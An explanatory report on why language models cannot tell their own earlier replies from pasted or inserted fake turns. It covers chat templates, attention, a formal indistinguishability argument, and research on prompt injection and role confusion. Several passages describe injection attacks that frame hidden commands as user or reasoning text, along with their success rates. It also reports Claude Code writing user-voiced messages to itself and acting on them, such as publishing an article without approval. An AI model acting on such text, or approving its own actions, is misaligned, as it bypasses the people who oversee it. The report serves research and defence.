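# Why language models cannot reliably distinguish real prior turns from pasted fake ones

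## What does a language model receive when it reads a conversation?

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use such a model to reply to each message a person types. The screen keeps the two speakers apart, usually in separate bubbles, but the model receives the person's messages, the earlier replies and any accompanying documents as one unbroken sequence. Any judgement about which of those replies the model really wrote has to start from that sequence.

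### Tokens and the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, includes a sample reply as raw numbers. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4." is 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is 17 both times, and the full stop is 13.

Everything the model reads before it produces a token is its context. From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on a sequence that is now one token longer, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds. In symbols, write x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens of the context and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training settled. The next token is then a draw from

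p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

The formula's only inputs are the weights and the tokens, with no separate input for who typed a token or when. The weights are the same for every conversation, so anything specific to this one must be in the tokens. The next section explains what this means for authorship.

### How a chat becomes one string

A language model trained only to predict the next token may continue a question instead of answering it. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which in 2020 might follow "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?". People worked around this by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. GPT-3's training text contained plenty of dialogue, so these labels made an answer the likely continuation. With ChatGPT, in 2022, users no longer had to type the labels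 themselves. Software now inserts them as role tags, usually made of special tokens, which are numbers reserved for marking structure. A role tag assigns the text after it to the system (standing instructions), the user, the assistant, the model's private reasoning, or a tool, such as a program that fetches web pages.

A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into a tagged sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models, states: "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Templates differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Zephyr's template marks the start of both user and assistant messages, while Mistral's marks only the start and end of each user message, and the assistant's text is whatever follows. Hugging Face warns that these models perform drastically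 worse with the wrong tags.

Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2?", the model answers "2 + 2 = 4.", and the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?". In the gpt-oss format, the model now reads this string: start marker, "user", message marker, "What is 2 + 2?", end marker, start marker, "assistant", channel marker, "final", message marker, "2 + 2 = 4.", end marker, start marker, "user", message marker, "What about 9 / 2?", end marker, and finally start marker, "assistant".

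The start marker is token 200006 and the end marker is 200007. The message marker, 200008, separates a message's header from its content, and the channel marker followed by "final" labels the reply as text for the user rather than reasoning. The role's name is an ordinary word token, such as 173781 for "assistant", and it works as a role because it comes right after 200006.

The "assistant" at the end is the generation prompt, which cues the model to answer the user. If the application leaves it out, the model may continue writing the user's message instead, according to Hugging Face. The last tokens therefore determine whether the model writes as the user or the assistant.

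Even when the application is honest, the middle message is a slightly edited copy of what the model generated. The model wrote a line of reasoning before "2 + 2 = 4." and ended the reply with a marker that halts generation. OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning from later turns, except during tool use, and to replace that marker with the ordinary end marker.

### Learning to continue as the assistant

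Developers first train a model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on conversations in its chat format. Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. OpenAI (2024) likewise described its models as fine-tuned on conversations in which the model plays the assistant. During fine-tuning, developers usually mask the user's tokens. The model still reads them, but, as Ye and colleagues explain, training does not score its predictions of them, so it is scored only on the assistant's text.

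The tags get their meaning from this practice. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe how a model is meant to read them in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the conference paper that accompanies their essay. The model should treat text under a user tag as outside input that may be hostile and needs a response, and text under an assistant tag as its own output, which it should trust and continue.

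The training data gives little support for that second reading, because much of the assistant text in fine-tuning data may come from someone other than the model. In Hugging Face's sample data set, a user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger and an assistant replies "The sun.", but a programmer typed both lines. A model fine-tuned on such data learns to continue from assistant text it never wrote, and this kind of training doesn't teach it to check who wrote that text.

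### The application keeps the history

Most software reaches a model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes that interface as stateless by default, meaning it keeps nothing between requests. The developer's application therefore stores the conversation and sends all of it each time. OpenAI also describes its text generation requests as "independent and stateless." When a user asks the tenth question in a chat, the model receives the first nine questions and answers again, together with the new question, as a single long input.

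Applications do not always send the whole conversation. Each model has a context window, which limits the combined number of tokens in a request and its reply. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the limit is 128,000. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the messages in a list and select the relevant ones for each call, because a long conversation will not fit. A model's "memory" of a conversation is whatever the application sends in that call. If the application drops the fourth exchange, the model receives no sign that it took place, and if the application rewrites a reply, the model receives only the rewritten version.

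Both companies now also offer to store the conversation history on their own servers. Anthropic has message threads in beta, which expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI lets developers chain a new request to a stored response, and saves responses for 30 days by default. The model still has to read the earlier turns, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

When the application stores the conversation file, anyone who can write to that file can change the earlier turns. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) treats conversation history as one more piece of infrastructure that an attacker can modify. It cites Kaya and colleagues, who examined seventeen third-party chatbot plugins used on more than ten thousand websites and found that eight sent conversation histories without any protection against forgery. Signed transcripts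 are one remedy, which relies on a check made outside the model.

### Genuine, pasted, inserted and prefilled turns

Several things can make a sentence look like something the model said. In the examples below, the sentence always recommends jasmine tea to go with a lemon cake.

| Case | Who produced the words | Where the words stand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine turn | The model, earlier in this conversation | Under assistant tags | The model recommends jasmine tea, and the application sends that reply back along with the user's next question |
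| Pasted turn | Usually someone else | Inside a user's message or a document | A user types the word "Assistant", a colon and the recommendation into the message box, then asks how long to steep the tea |
| Inserted turn | Someone else | Under assistant tags, as a finished message | A developer writes the recommendation into the message list as the assistant's entry |
| Prefill | Someone else, up to the point where the model takes over | Under assistant tags, as an unfinished message | A developer supplies "I recommend", and the model continues with "jasmine tea" |

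The pasted turn and the inserted turn can contain the same words and look equally convincing to a human reader, but their tags differ. A pasted turn sits between the markers of the user's message, and the label "Assistant:" in front of it is ordinary text. A user can also type the start marker's characters, which many models' documentation prints in full. Whether those characters become a real marker depends on the tokenizer, the program that converts text into token numbers.

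A careful application can either reject a typed marker or encode it as ordinary text. OpenAI's tokenizer, in a copy of the code that GeneNetwork hosts, raises an error by default when text matches a special token, because, according to a comment in the code, people can use such tokens to trick a model. A tokenizer from the machine-learning framework PyTorch is set to encode the characters as regular text, so the model receives several ordinary tokens. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a reasoning tag typed into Claude might become three tokens (an opening bracket, the word "think" and a closing bracket), whereas the real tag is one token. Either way, token number 200006 never appears inside a user's message to gpt-oss.

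Some applications carelessly let the tokenizer convert typed markers into real ones. A user could then type the markers that end their message and start an assistant turn. Text added this way has real markers around it, so it counts as inserted even though it came through the message box.

A conversation can include assistant turns that the model didn't write without anyone intending to deceive it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that they can write such messages themselves. OpenAI's *Conversation state* demonstrates the message list with a knock-knock joke in which the developer supplies the assistant's "Who's there?". Developers may do this, for example, to show the model the style of answer they want. If an application switches models halfway through a chat, the second model also receives the first one's replies as assistant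 messages.

If a developer had typed "2 + 2 = 4." into the assistant's entry in the arithmetic example, and no model had ever answered the question, the string of numbers would be exactly the same. The model can therefore judge whether a turn was inserted only from its wording and how well that wording fits the rest of the conversation. With a pasted turn, the model also has the tags, whether or not it uses them well.

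Someone typing into an ordinary chat app normally controls only the user's messages, so they can paste a fake turn into a message but cannot insert one into the conversation history. A developer who builds the request can do both.

Unlike an inserted turn, a prefill is unfinished. Anthropic uses the term only for text that the developer writes in an assistant message at the end of the message list. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and gives three options, the developer starts the reply with "The answer is (", and the model adds only the letter C. To prefill a reply, Hugging Face's library leaves off the tokens that would end the message, so the model carries on from there. The library can also prefill a model's reasoning, so that the model continues from thoughts that somebody else wrote.

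The API returns only the continuation, so the developer's code has to join it to the prefill. If the application stores the joined text and sends it back at the next turn, the history contains an assistant message that the model only partly wrote, and nothing marks where the prefill ends. Anthropic's API now returns an error if a developer prefills a model newer than the Claude 4.5 generation. This restriction covers only the last message in the list, so developers can still insert turns earlier in the conversation. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can still prefill it.

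### Words the model wrote somewhere else

A pasted turn can be hard to classify as real or fake. For example, a model recommends jasmine tea to someone with a lemon cake, and a developer later copies that sentence into the assistant's slot of a different chat, about what to drink with a curry. The model wrote the sentence but never gave it as advice about curry.

Researchers call text on-policy if the model itself generated it in this context, and off-policy if it came from any other source. Monday's sentence is off-policy on Tuesday because the model wrote it in a different context. It is as false a record of the curry conversation as anything a stranger could have typed, so it belongs with the inserted turns. It is harder to detect than most of them because its wording does sound like this model's.

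Users often produce a milder version of this case by copying yesterday's answer into today's chat and asking for more. The model did write that answer, but nothing in today's context confirms it. A developer can also keep the model's reply and change the question above it, for example from lemon cake to curry. The recorded exchange then never took place, even though the model wrote every word under the assistant tag in that same conversation.

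## Why does nothing in the computation mark a turn as the model's own?

The text a model receives doesn't record who produced an earlier reply, but the computer running the model might. As the model writes, the software around it stores the results of earlier computation and reuses them for every new token. If the stored results included some sign that the model had generated a sentence itself, the model could use it when a user asked who wrote the sentence.

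### One step of generation

Suppose a user asks, "Tea or coffee with lemon cake? One word, please." Say the model gives 80% to "Tea" as the next token and 20% to "Coffee". That is all the model does in this step. A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Tea" if the number is below 0.8. If it picks "Tea", it appends the token and runs the model again to get the full stop.

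On that second run, "Tea" is input, like everything before it. *HACK* (2025), a paper on making this loop faster, describes how the software feeds each generated token back in and the model then computes the same quantities for it as for a token of the user's question. The model never receives the random number that selected "Tea". If the number had been 0.93, the model would have continued from "Coffee", and its input still wouldn't have shown that a number had been drawn.

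### Attention and the key-value cache

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Write hᵢ for the list at position i as it enters a layer. The layer multiplies hᵢ by three fixed tables of weights to get three shorter lists, called the query qᵢ, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

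αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ₌₁…ᵢ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The output of attention at position i is a weighted sum of the values:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

If there are two positions, with scores 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first position's value. The layer adds this output to hᵢ, processes the result further, and passes it to the next layer.

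Many models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the scores reflect how far apart two tokens are. The formula has no term for where a token came from. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) proposes adding one and describes the standard attention score as a function of content alone.

The computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values. The software therefore stores them in the key-value cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache grows by 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3 4B, a model with about four billion weights. Every number in the cache is part of a key or a value.

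At the bottom of the stack, the list at position j depends only on the token xⱼ. Each layer above computes its list for position j from the lists at positions 1 to j in the layer below. So every cached key and value at position j is a function of the tokens x₁, …, xⱼ and the model's weights. Qasim and colleagues state the general property that the next-token probabilities depend on the current internal lists, "independent of how that state was produced". If "Tea" follows the same tokens, its keys and values are the same whether the model sampled it or a developer typed it. Methods for auditing companies that run models rely on this. In *TOPLOC* (2025), for example, an outsider feeds the same inputs to the same model and checks that the intermediate numbers match.

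### Rounding differences

On real hardware, the software can process supplied tokens in parallel because it has them all at the start, but it has to process generated tokens one at a time. (Engineers also call the parallel mode "prefill", but they mean processing the entire prompt, not just an opening that a developer wrote for the reply.) *DiFR* (2025), another paper on auditing, notes that the two modes perform the same mathematical operations. However, computers round their results, so the modes can produce slightly different numbers if they add in different orders. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

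In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three open models on mathematics problems, once with the cache and once recomputing everything at each step. In 16-bit arithmetic the two runs produced different text every time, even when the software always picked the most probable token, but in 32-bit arithmetic every token matched. Qasim and colleagues found identical text with and without the cache on six models, but they compared only 30 tokens per run, against up to 128 in the other study. In a longer run, rounding has more chances to change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked.

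Chodavarapu and Xu stress that the differences are repeatable, so the cached numbers could in principle carry a faint trace of whether the software processed a token singly or in bulk. That trace would still be a poor sign of authorship, because when an application sends a conversation back for the next turn, the software usually reads the model's old reply in bulk with everything else, as it would read a reply someone had typed. A provider that kept the old cache could preserve the difference, but neither paper tested whether a model can use it.

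### The same question after the same tokens

Suppose the model answered "Tea." in one conversation, while in another a developer typed "Tea." into the assistant's entry and no model answered. In both, the user then asks, "Did you write that?"

The model receives the same sequence x in both cases, so its probabilities for the next token are the same, apart from rounding. The same is true for each later token, given the same sampled tokens before it. The whole answer therefore has the same distribution whether or not the model wrote "Tea."

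Call the probability that it answers "not me" p. With the typed reply, "not me" is correct, so the model is right with probability p. With the genuine reply it is right with probability 1 − p. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is

½ [p + (1 − p)] = ½.

Suppose the model labels any reply as fake with probability p, and p is 10%. It correctly labels 10 of 100 typed replies as fake and 90 of 100 genuine replies as its own, so it gets 100 out of 200 right. With p at 60%, it gets 60 typed replies and 40 genuine replies right, which is again 100 out of 200.

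Rewording the question, using a different model or training the model further can change p, but p changes by the same amount in both conversations. Asking the model to think first doesn't help either, because its reasoning is also sampled text and has the same distribution in both cases. A model can still be accurate without being able to tell genuine replies from fake ones. If 99 out of 100 such replies in some application are genuine, a model that claims every one of them is right 99% of the time.

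### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies only when two histories match token for token. If the developer had typed "A robust Assam, old bean", the input would be a different sequence, and p could differ too. The wording of a turn can be evidence, sometimes strong evidence, of who wrote it.

Some of that evidence may come from the positions before the reply. The model computed its 80% probability for "Tea" at the last position before the answer, and the keys and values from that position stay available to later ones. If the next word is "Coffee", a later layer could in principle compare it with traces of that prediction. But those traces depend only on the tokens, so they are the same whether the sampler or a developer supplied the word, and a typed "Tea." fits them as well as a genuine one.

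The argument does not apply to a pasted turn, because its tags differ from a genuine turn's, and a model could in theory always tell the two apart. A model that can look up an outside log of the conversation also receives extra tokens, which may show whether a turn is genuine.

### Replies without their reasoning

Many assistants write private reasoning before a reply, which can also make a genuine history differ from a typed one. Suppose the genuine "Tea." followed two hundred tokens of reasoning about sugar and tannins. If that reasoning is still in the context at the next turn, the genuine history contains tokens that the typed one lacks. If it has been removed, the two histories are identical.

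Whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context depends on the provider and the model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API keeps it all by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. For older models, the API strips it once the user sends a new message. By default, OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 don't receive reasoning from earlier turns, while GPT-5.6 models do if the application sends it back or links the stored response. For Gemini 3, Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to return the encrypted reasoning during function calls, when the model is using a tool, but only recommends returning it for ordinary text replies.

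Reasoning can also disappear on models that normally keep it. Anthropic lets developers leave out the reasoning from earlier turns when no tool call is in progress. A chat that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses its earlier reasoning, because Opus 5.5 can't read Fable's. OpenAI carries reasoning over only within one model family. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out rules that cover every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only newer accounts on several other models. Under these rules, a request fails if the conversation before a block of reasoning has been edited, unless the developer has chosen to have the API drop the affected reasoning instead.

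When the steps that led to a reply are no longer in the context, the model rereads the reply without them. The result of a long calculation may have been almost certain after a page of working, but it can look arbitrary right after the question. A genuine turn can therefore seem less like the model's own work.

If an earlier Claude turn still includes its reasoning, that is useful evidence that the turn is real, because Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and verifies that Claude generated it when the application sends it back. A developer who types "Tea." as Claude's reply can't make up reasoning to go with it. Missing reasoning proves much less, since Claude can skip it for simple questions and developers may legitimately omit it. With a downloadable model, a person can write the reasoning as well as the reply.

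### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make a broader claim about a related problem, prompt injection, in which text from a user or a web page takes control of a model against its developer's instructions. In their June preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, they argue that no defence inside a standard transformer can rule out prompt injection completely.

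They start from a security requirement that they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Certain decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, may depend on what untrusted text means but not on how somebody encoded it. A model that refuses a harmful request in plain English should also refuse it in base64, a scheme that writes data as a string of letters and digits. The theorem covers models in which

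- trusted and untrusted text pass through the same computation,
- no fixed mechanism, out of the user's reach, keeps the two apart, and
- the protected decisions come out of that shared computation.

The first step of the proof concerns provenance, meaning whether a piece of text is trusted. Let Z be the numbers inside the model from which someone tries to work this out, and suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

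P* = ½ (1 − D),

where D is the total variation distance between the distribution of Z for trusted text and its distribution for untrusted text. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so perfect recovery requires D = 1.

Pant and colleagues prove that D is below 1 for single tokens at the input. The word "the", for example, occurs in both instructions and user messages, and the model turns it into the same list of numbers each time. Across three tokenizers, they found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in 50,000 user messages. They assume, but do not prove, that there is also an overlap deeper in the network, where the numbers at each position also depend on the surrounding text.

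They support that assumption with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the model's internal numbers over each of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages, then measured how far apart the two groups were. The distance was 0.61 at the input, rose to 0.91 at layer 8, and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret this as evidence that the model can't sustain the separation. But the overlap remains an assumption, because the measure doesn't give the error rate of the best possible classifier, and system prompts differ from user messages in subject matter as well as source.

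Pant and colleagues then add two points to their proof. The model must give some attention to untrusted positions to answer users at all, so untrusted text enters the computation behind the protected decisions. Training also covers only finitely many of the infinitely many ways to encode a request, so good behaviour on the training cases does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. They conclude that no mechanism within the shared computation can guarantee the requirement.

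The premises show only that the requirement isn't guaranteed to hold for encodings outside the training set. The proof's last step concludes that it fails for some such encoding, which doesn't follow, because a model might happen to behave correctly on a case that nobody has checked. In the preprint's small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attacks. Pant and colleagues say that imperfect defences are still worth having.

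They also reply to the objection that models already have ways of telling instructions from data, and they sort these into three tiers.

| Tier | What it provides | Verdict of Pant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Where a token stands in the sequence | Allows a guess about the source, but no guarantee |
| Markers | Role tags and similar tokens | An attacker can type them into untrusted text |
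| Immutable labels | A source tag on each token that users cannot write and that survives through every layer | Escapes the theorem |

The claim that role markers are unreliable holds only for applications that carelessly convert typed markers into real ones. In other applications the markers are reliable, and a network could in principle use them to identify every token's role without error. How much the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap would then depend on training, and couldn't be determined by mathematics alone.

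### From instructions to authorship

The error formula also applies if "trusted" is replaced with "written by the model" and "untrusted" with "written by someone else". For two identical histories ending in "Tea.", the model's internal numbers are the same whoever wrote that turn, so D is 0 and the lowest possible error rate is one half. Here we don't have to assume the overlap, and the result holds however well the model was trained.

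Across many conversations D is usually above 0. Say the model answers "Tea." 80% of the time and "Coffee." 20%, while the developer types each of them half the time. Then

D = ½ (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3,

and the lowest error rate is 35%. The best strategy is to claim every "Tea." and disown every "Coffee.", which is right for 80% of the model's replies and 50% of the developer's, a balanced accuracy of 65%. Longer replies leave more room for the two to differ, and with a developer who writes in a very distinctive style D could come close to 1. The formula therefore doesn't imply that models must fail to recognise their own writing in general.

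Pant and colleagues extend their formula to attackers who choose their text to make D small. A forger can easily do this for authorship by using wording from the same model.

The rest of the theorem applies less well here. An inserted turn does influence later answers through the same weighted sum as any other text, whether or not the model would deny having written it. But the argument from endless encodings has no counterpart, because Semantic-Faithful Control requires a model to ignore differences of form between texts with the same meaning, and those differences are much of what a model would need to recognise its own writing.

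Positions and markers are also less useful for detecting inserted turns than for detecting prompt injection. An inserted "Tea." sits between real assistant tags, exactly where a genuine reply would be, so the forger doesn't need to fake any markers. Only a label from outside the model could separate the two. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the application gives every token one of four labels, including one for the assistant's own earlier tokens. They assume that no attacker controls the labeling. If a developer types "Tea." into the assistant's entry and the application labels everything in that entry as the assistant's own, the model receives the same tokens and labels as it would after a genuine reply.

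## If role tags exist, why do models mistake pasted text for a real turn?

A pasted turn sits under the user's tags, so a model could in principle always tell it from a genuine one. To find any token's role, the model only has to look back to the most recent real marker and read the role name next to it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, note that a two-layer transformer could do this. Yet every model they tested could be led to assign text to the wrong role.

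Ye and colleagues call this error role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, regardless of its tag. They looked for it in the numbers a model computes while reading, before it starts to answer.

### Role probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal numbers. A probe trained on ordinary chats to tell user text from assistant text could succeed on wording alone, because users mostly ask questions and assistants mostly answer them. We therefore couldn't learn anything about the tags from its scores.

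For each model, Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text and put a copy of each under system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. One passage advertised a barbecue class for beginners. If the model's internal numbers for "class" differ between the user copy and the tool copy, the tags must have caused the difference, because the wording is identical. The team also added random filler where a chat format would otherwise have put one role's copy at later positions than the others.

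For a token whose internal list of numbers is h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights w and b. The output is a set of percentages that add up to 100. Ye and colleagues call these percentages Userness, Assistantness, CoTness (for "chain of thought", the model's reasoning) and so on. This report calls them the user score, the assistant score and the reasoning score. Each probe works on a single layer, and the main results come from the middle of the model.

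A probe also had to identify roles correctly in real conversations, although its training data contained none. A probe that had only learned a quirk of the artificial data would probably have failed.

### One conversation under three sets of tags

The first test used a chat in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then whether to grow them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. With the correct tags, the model's private reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%. The user's messages scored 3% and the model's replies 5%.

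Ye and colleagues then deleted every tag and left the words unchanged. The reasoning text still scored 83% for reasoning, even though the probe had learned only what tags do. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, as if someone had pasted it there, and the reasoning text scored 85% for reasoning and 2% for user.

The model's replies are the closest thing in this test to a pasted turn. Their assistant score was 96% under correct tags and 92% inside the user's message, where their user score was 1%. As far as this probe can measure, replies pasted into a user message have almost the same role signal as they do in a real history.

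Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and writing style shift the model's internal numbers in the same direction, and that style shifts them further. In ordinary chats, the tag and the style indicate the same role, so nobody notices which has the stronger effect.

### Four models

A single chat about tomatoes could be a fluke, so the team repeated the test on 200 conversations with four models. The human messages came from two public collections. Each model wrote its own replies, so the assistant text was always in that model's style. The team then put the whole conversation inside tool tags, which normally mark outside data such as a web page. If tags alone determined which role a model assigned to text, the tool score would be close to 100% for everything.

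| Model | User text: user score under user tags | User text: user score under tool tags | Replies: assistant score under assistant tags | Replies: assistant score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

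The tags had some effect. In gpt-oss-120b, user text had a user score 23 times its tool score when it was in user tags, and 8 times when it was in tool tags. The ratio would have had to fall below 1 for the tool score to be higher. The pattern was similar from the early layers to the late ones.

Each model wrote the replies itself, so the table shows what happens when someone pastes text in the model's own voice. A clumsy imitation might score much lower, but a good one may not. When another model wrote imitations of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and the team placed them in user messages, they averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b's real reasoning.

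### A role stated in plain words

A plain statement of who is speaking also affects the scores, so a forger doesn't need to get the style right. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages and had an agent (a model that can use tools and act on a computer) fetch and summarise the pages. They surrounded the command with 212 frames, some attributing it to the user, others to a tool or an assistant, and 30 naming no role. They then measured the command's user score, excluding the frame.

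Frames that named the user made up 24% of all frames but filled the entire top 5% by user score. A label that anybody can type therefore moves the model's internal numbers the way a real user tag does. One of the five frames with the lowest user scores labelled the command as an assistant's message.

The user scores also predicted whether the agent carried out the command. Across 1,000 attempts, it did so 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. In a regression that controlled for the role each frame named, an increase of ten percentage points in the user score still multiplied the odds of the agent doing so by about 1.8.

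In a separate set of 626 attempts, the injected text posed as the model's reasoning. Success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. This second result is slightly harder to interpret because half of the passages were rewordings of the other half in ordinary prose, with the same argument. Rewording lowered the average reasoning score from 79% to 29%, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. Comparing high and low scores therefore partly means comparing two versions of each text, and rewording may change more than the role signal.

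### Shortcuts learned in training

Edelman and colleagues offer an explanation for why models rely so little on role tags. In ordinary training data, short requests are nearly always under user tags, and blocks of structured data are nearly always under tool tags. A model that goes by how the text looks will therefore do as well on that data as one that goes by the tags. Training won't favour the tags unless the data includes cases where the tag and the look of the text conflict.

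Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, identified two such shortcuts in a controlled experiment with only two roles. The system message set a task, and the model had to treat everything in the user's message as data for that task, even if it looked like a request. In one example, the task is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right output is "Hypothetical". A model that starts discussing immortality has treated the user's text as an instruction.

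They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 2,300 harmless examples of this kind. They then tested the models on attacks, in which the system message told the model to check a password and the user tried to get around the check. The fine-tuning data contained no attacks, so the models couldn't pass by remembering what attacks look like.

The training raised Llama's accuracy from 10% to 90% on one set of attacks and from 0% to 86% on another, but accuracy reached only 33% on the remaining two. When Wang and colleagues then swapped the system and user text in their validation examples, the outputs hardly changed, although a model that relied on roles should have given different answers. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions, and it followed them even when they came from the user.

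Adding swapped examples to the training data raised accuracy to between 72% and 96%. But the resulting model used a different shortcut and treated whatever came first in the context as the instruction. On one password test, its score fell from 100% to below 50% when the researchers put general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the task. Putting the same sentences after the task lowered the score much less.

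The meaning of the extra sentences might have confused the model, so Wang and colleagues tried inserting empty tokens instead. In another test, they changed only the position numbers that mark where each token stands. In both tests, the model followed the system's task less reliably as the task's distance from the start grew.

Ye and colleagues found a similar dependence in gpt-oss-20b, without any fine-tuning of their own. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at position 100. Untagged text at the beginning had a system score close to 100%, while the real system message scored about 5%. They tested only this model, and they caution that companies train models on system messages in very different ways.

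Wang and colleagues propose fixing this by marking the boundary between roles in the position numbers. If the last system token is number 8, the first user token would normally be number 9. They add a fixed gap of, say, 512, so it becomes number 521, and the numbering continues from there. Then they fine-tune the model with the gap in place, so every user token's position indicates which side of the boundary it is on.

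On Llama, the gap raised accuracy from 33% to 62% on one set of attacks and from 86% to 94% on another. Accuracy on a third set rose only from 33% to 37%, and on the fourth it fell slightly, from 90% to 85%. On Gemma, accuracy on the two harder sets rose from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. Accuracy on ordinary password checks hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also tried training the markers to stand out more, which had little effect.

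The experiments covered only one system message followed by one user message. A long chat would need a comparable signal at every change of speaker. A gap would at least keep a pasted turn on the user's side of the boundary, since its placement depends on where the message really begins and ends. Other designs attach a label to each token.

### When a model takes its own words for the user's

The opposite mistake also happens. On the project page for their paper, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction. This can be dangerous with an agent, because people approve risky actions through user messages.

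In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes two cases involving Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, he asked it for the five worst typos in a draft article, and it found five real ones. It then wrote a message saying that the typos were all intentional and asking itself to deploy, and it published the article without fixing them. When he asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second, it asked whether to continue a search for flights, answered itself with thanks and some remarks about prices, and stopped.

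On the forum LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code, using both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, sometimes wrote messages to itself beginning with "Human:" while monitoring training runs, and then acted on them. A reader replied that Claude had asked whether to save some changes and then answered yes on the user's behalf. Claude agreed that the message "wasn't yours" only after the user objected, so its agreement isn't much evidence that it could recognise its own writing. A user of Cursor, another coding application, described the same kind of error with Opus 4.7 in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*.

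Role confusion would explain these cases well. Text that sounds like a user has a high user score even under tool tags, so a similar effect under assistant tags would not be surprising. But the software around the model could also be at fault. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) at first assumed that Claude Code was storing the model's own messages under the user's tags. If so, the model correctly read tags that were wrong. He became less sure when readers reported similar behaviour in other products, including ChatGPT, often in conversations that had nearly filled the context window. Screenshots can't settle the question because they don't show the tags the model received.

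Whatever the cause, the first step differs from the pasted-turn case because the model has to write a line in the user's voice before anyone can misattribute it.

### What a linear probe can miss

Much of the evidence for role confusion comes from probes and from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which was used for the tomato conversation, the position test and both links to behaviour. Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested cleanly separates user text from assistant text along a straight line in its internal numbers, but that fewer models separate reasoning this way and gpt-oss-20b does so unusually well. The reasoning results may therefore generalise less well to other models than the user and assistant results do.

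A linear probe also measures only certain directions. When a pasted reply has a user score of 1%, style has outweighed the tag along those directions, but the model could still hold the tag's information elsewhere. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that tags and style share a feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".

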